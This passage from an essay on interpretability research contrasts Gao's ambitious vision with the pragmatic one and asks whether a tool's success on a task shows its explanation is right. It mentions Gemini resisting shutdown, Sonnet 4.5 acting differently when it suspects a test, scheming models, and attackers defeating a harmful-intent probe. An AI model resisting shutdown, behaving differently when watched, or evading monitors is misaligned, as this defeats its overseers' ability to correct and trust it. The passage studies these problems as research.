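Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations in their survey. A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended ambitious interpretability in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, which may be misleading, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. He thinks a full mechanistic account would help most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

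Gao's other argument concerns future models, which may differ greatly from present ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works can judge whether it will keep working, or at least notice when it is about to fail. Gao compares working without that understanding to repairing software by changing settings until the fault goes away, which may work but leaves nobody knowing what would bring the fault back.

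Gao disputes the claim, common among pragmatists, that ambitious research lacks clear feedback. He says it has demanding tests that nobody has come close to passing. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance remains. On the strongest tests he can think of, every existing technique scores "precisely zero", so researchers use weaker ones. He recognises an incentive problem like the one Shlegeris described for causal scrubbing, since a paper that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older paper that passed an easy one. To address this, he wants the field to value rigour more.

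One reader replied that full understanding is probably unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a reliable answer to one question would require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes it. The reader thought self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make such arguments hard in practice, and saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for less than this. Another reader thought ambitious methods could ultimately achieve more, because developers who rely on a warning signal also create pressure for models to evade it, while a full account might let them remove the cause of the warning.

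Others object to choosing projects by their expected usefulness. Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to pursue it, but they think curiosity already draws more researchers to it than its value justifies. Lindsey's practice lies between undirected research and choosing projects by usefulness. According to Nanda and colleagues, he values objective tasks as a final check but finds them of little help during the research itself, and on one project his group explored for a month or two before it had anything to test.

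### Whether success can stand in for a correct explanation

As with causal scrubbing, success on a practical task only weakly supports an explanation if a wrong explanation would probably have succeeded too. Successful edits with ROME and with random dictionaries are examples.

A tool that works for the wrong reason may also fail when conditions change. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The latent would have performed about as well on a new test set from the same source, but probably much worse if the last character of every text had been removed.

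A nearly correct explanation can also mislead if it is too broad. Another latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English data, so a user who needed only an English detector would never have noticed the problem.

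Tests on changed data can expose these faults, provided the change resembles what the tool will face. The linear probe for harmful intent passed a fairly hard test of this kind, so it is a reasonable choice for catching new jailbreaks similar to those in the study. Its success does not show that Gemma uses the direction the probe reads, and it is little evidence that the probe would withstand an opponent trying to defeat it. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers left a probe catching nothing, though they needed access to the probe or control over training.

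Failure on a task is just as ambiguous, because a correct explanation may have no practical use. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. Its latents might match the model's concepts exactly, but harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of them. Their result is good evidence against using current SAEs for this task, but weaker evidence that the latents don't match the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested that more directly, using artificial data whose true features were known. Sometimes a simpler remedy makes an explanation unnecessary. Finding a complete circuit for Gemini's resistance to shutdown would have taken far longer than writing one clearer instruction, which already stopped the resistance every time in that model.

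A company needs the explanation less when it can check the outcome. A filter for harmful prompts faces new attempts every day, and its operators can measure how many it catches and replace it when it fails, without knowing the mechanism. Nobody can yet measure how well a method will expose deception in a model more capable than any that exists, so confidence in the method has to come from knowing why it works on present models. Gao's argument is most persuasive for methods like this, but no leading model has been explained completely enough to provide that confidence.

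Researchers could still get evidence about the explanation for Sonnet 4.5 by steering with the same vectors in situations where neither the model's activations nor its text shows any sign that it suspects a test. If the vectors only remove suspicion, they should have little effect there. If misconduct rises anyway, the vectors are adding something else, and the figure of 8 or 9 per cent overstates what the original test missed.
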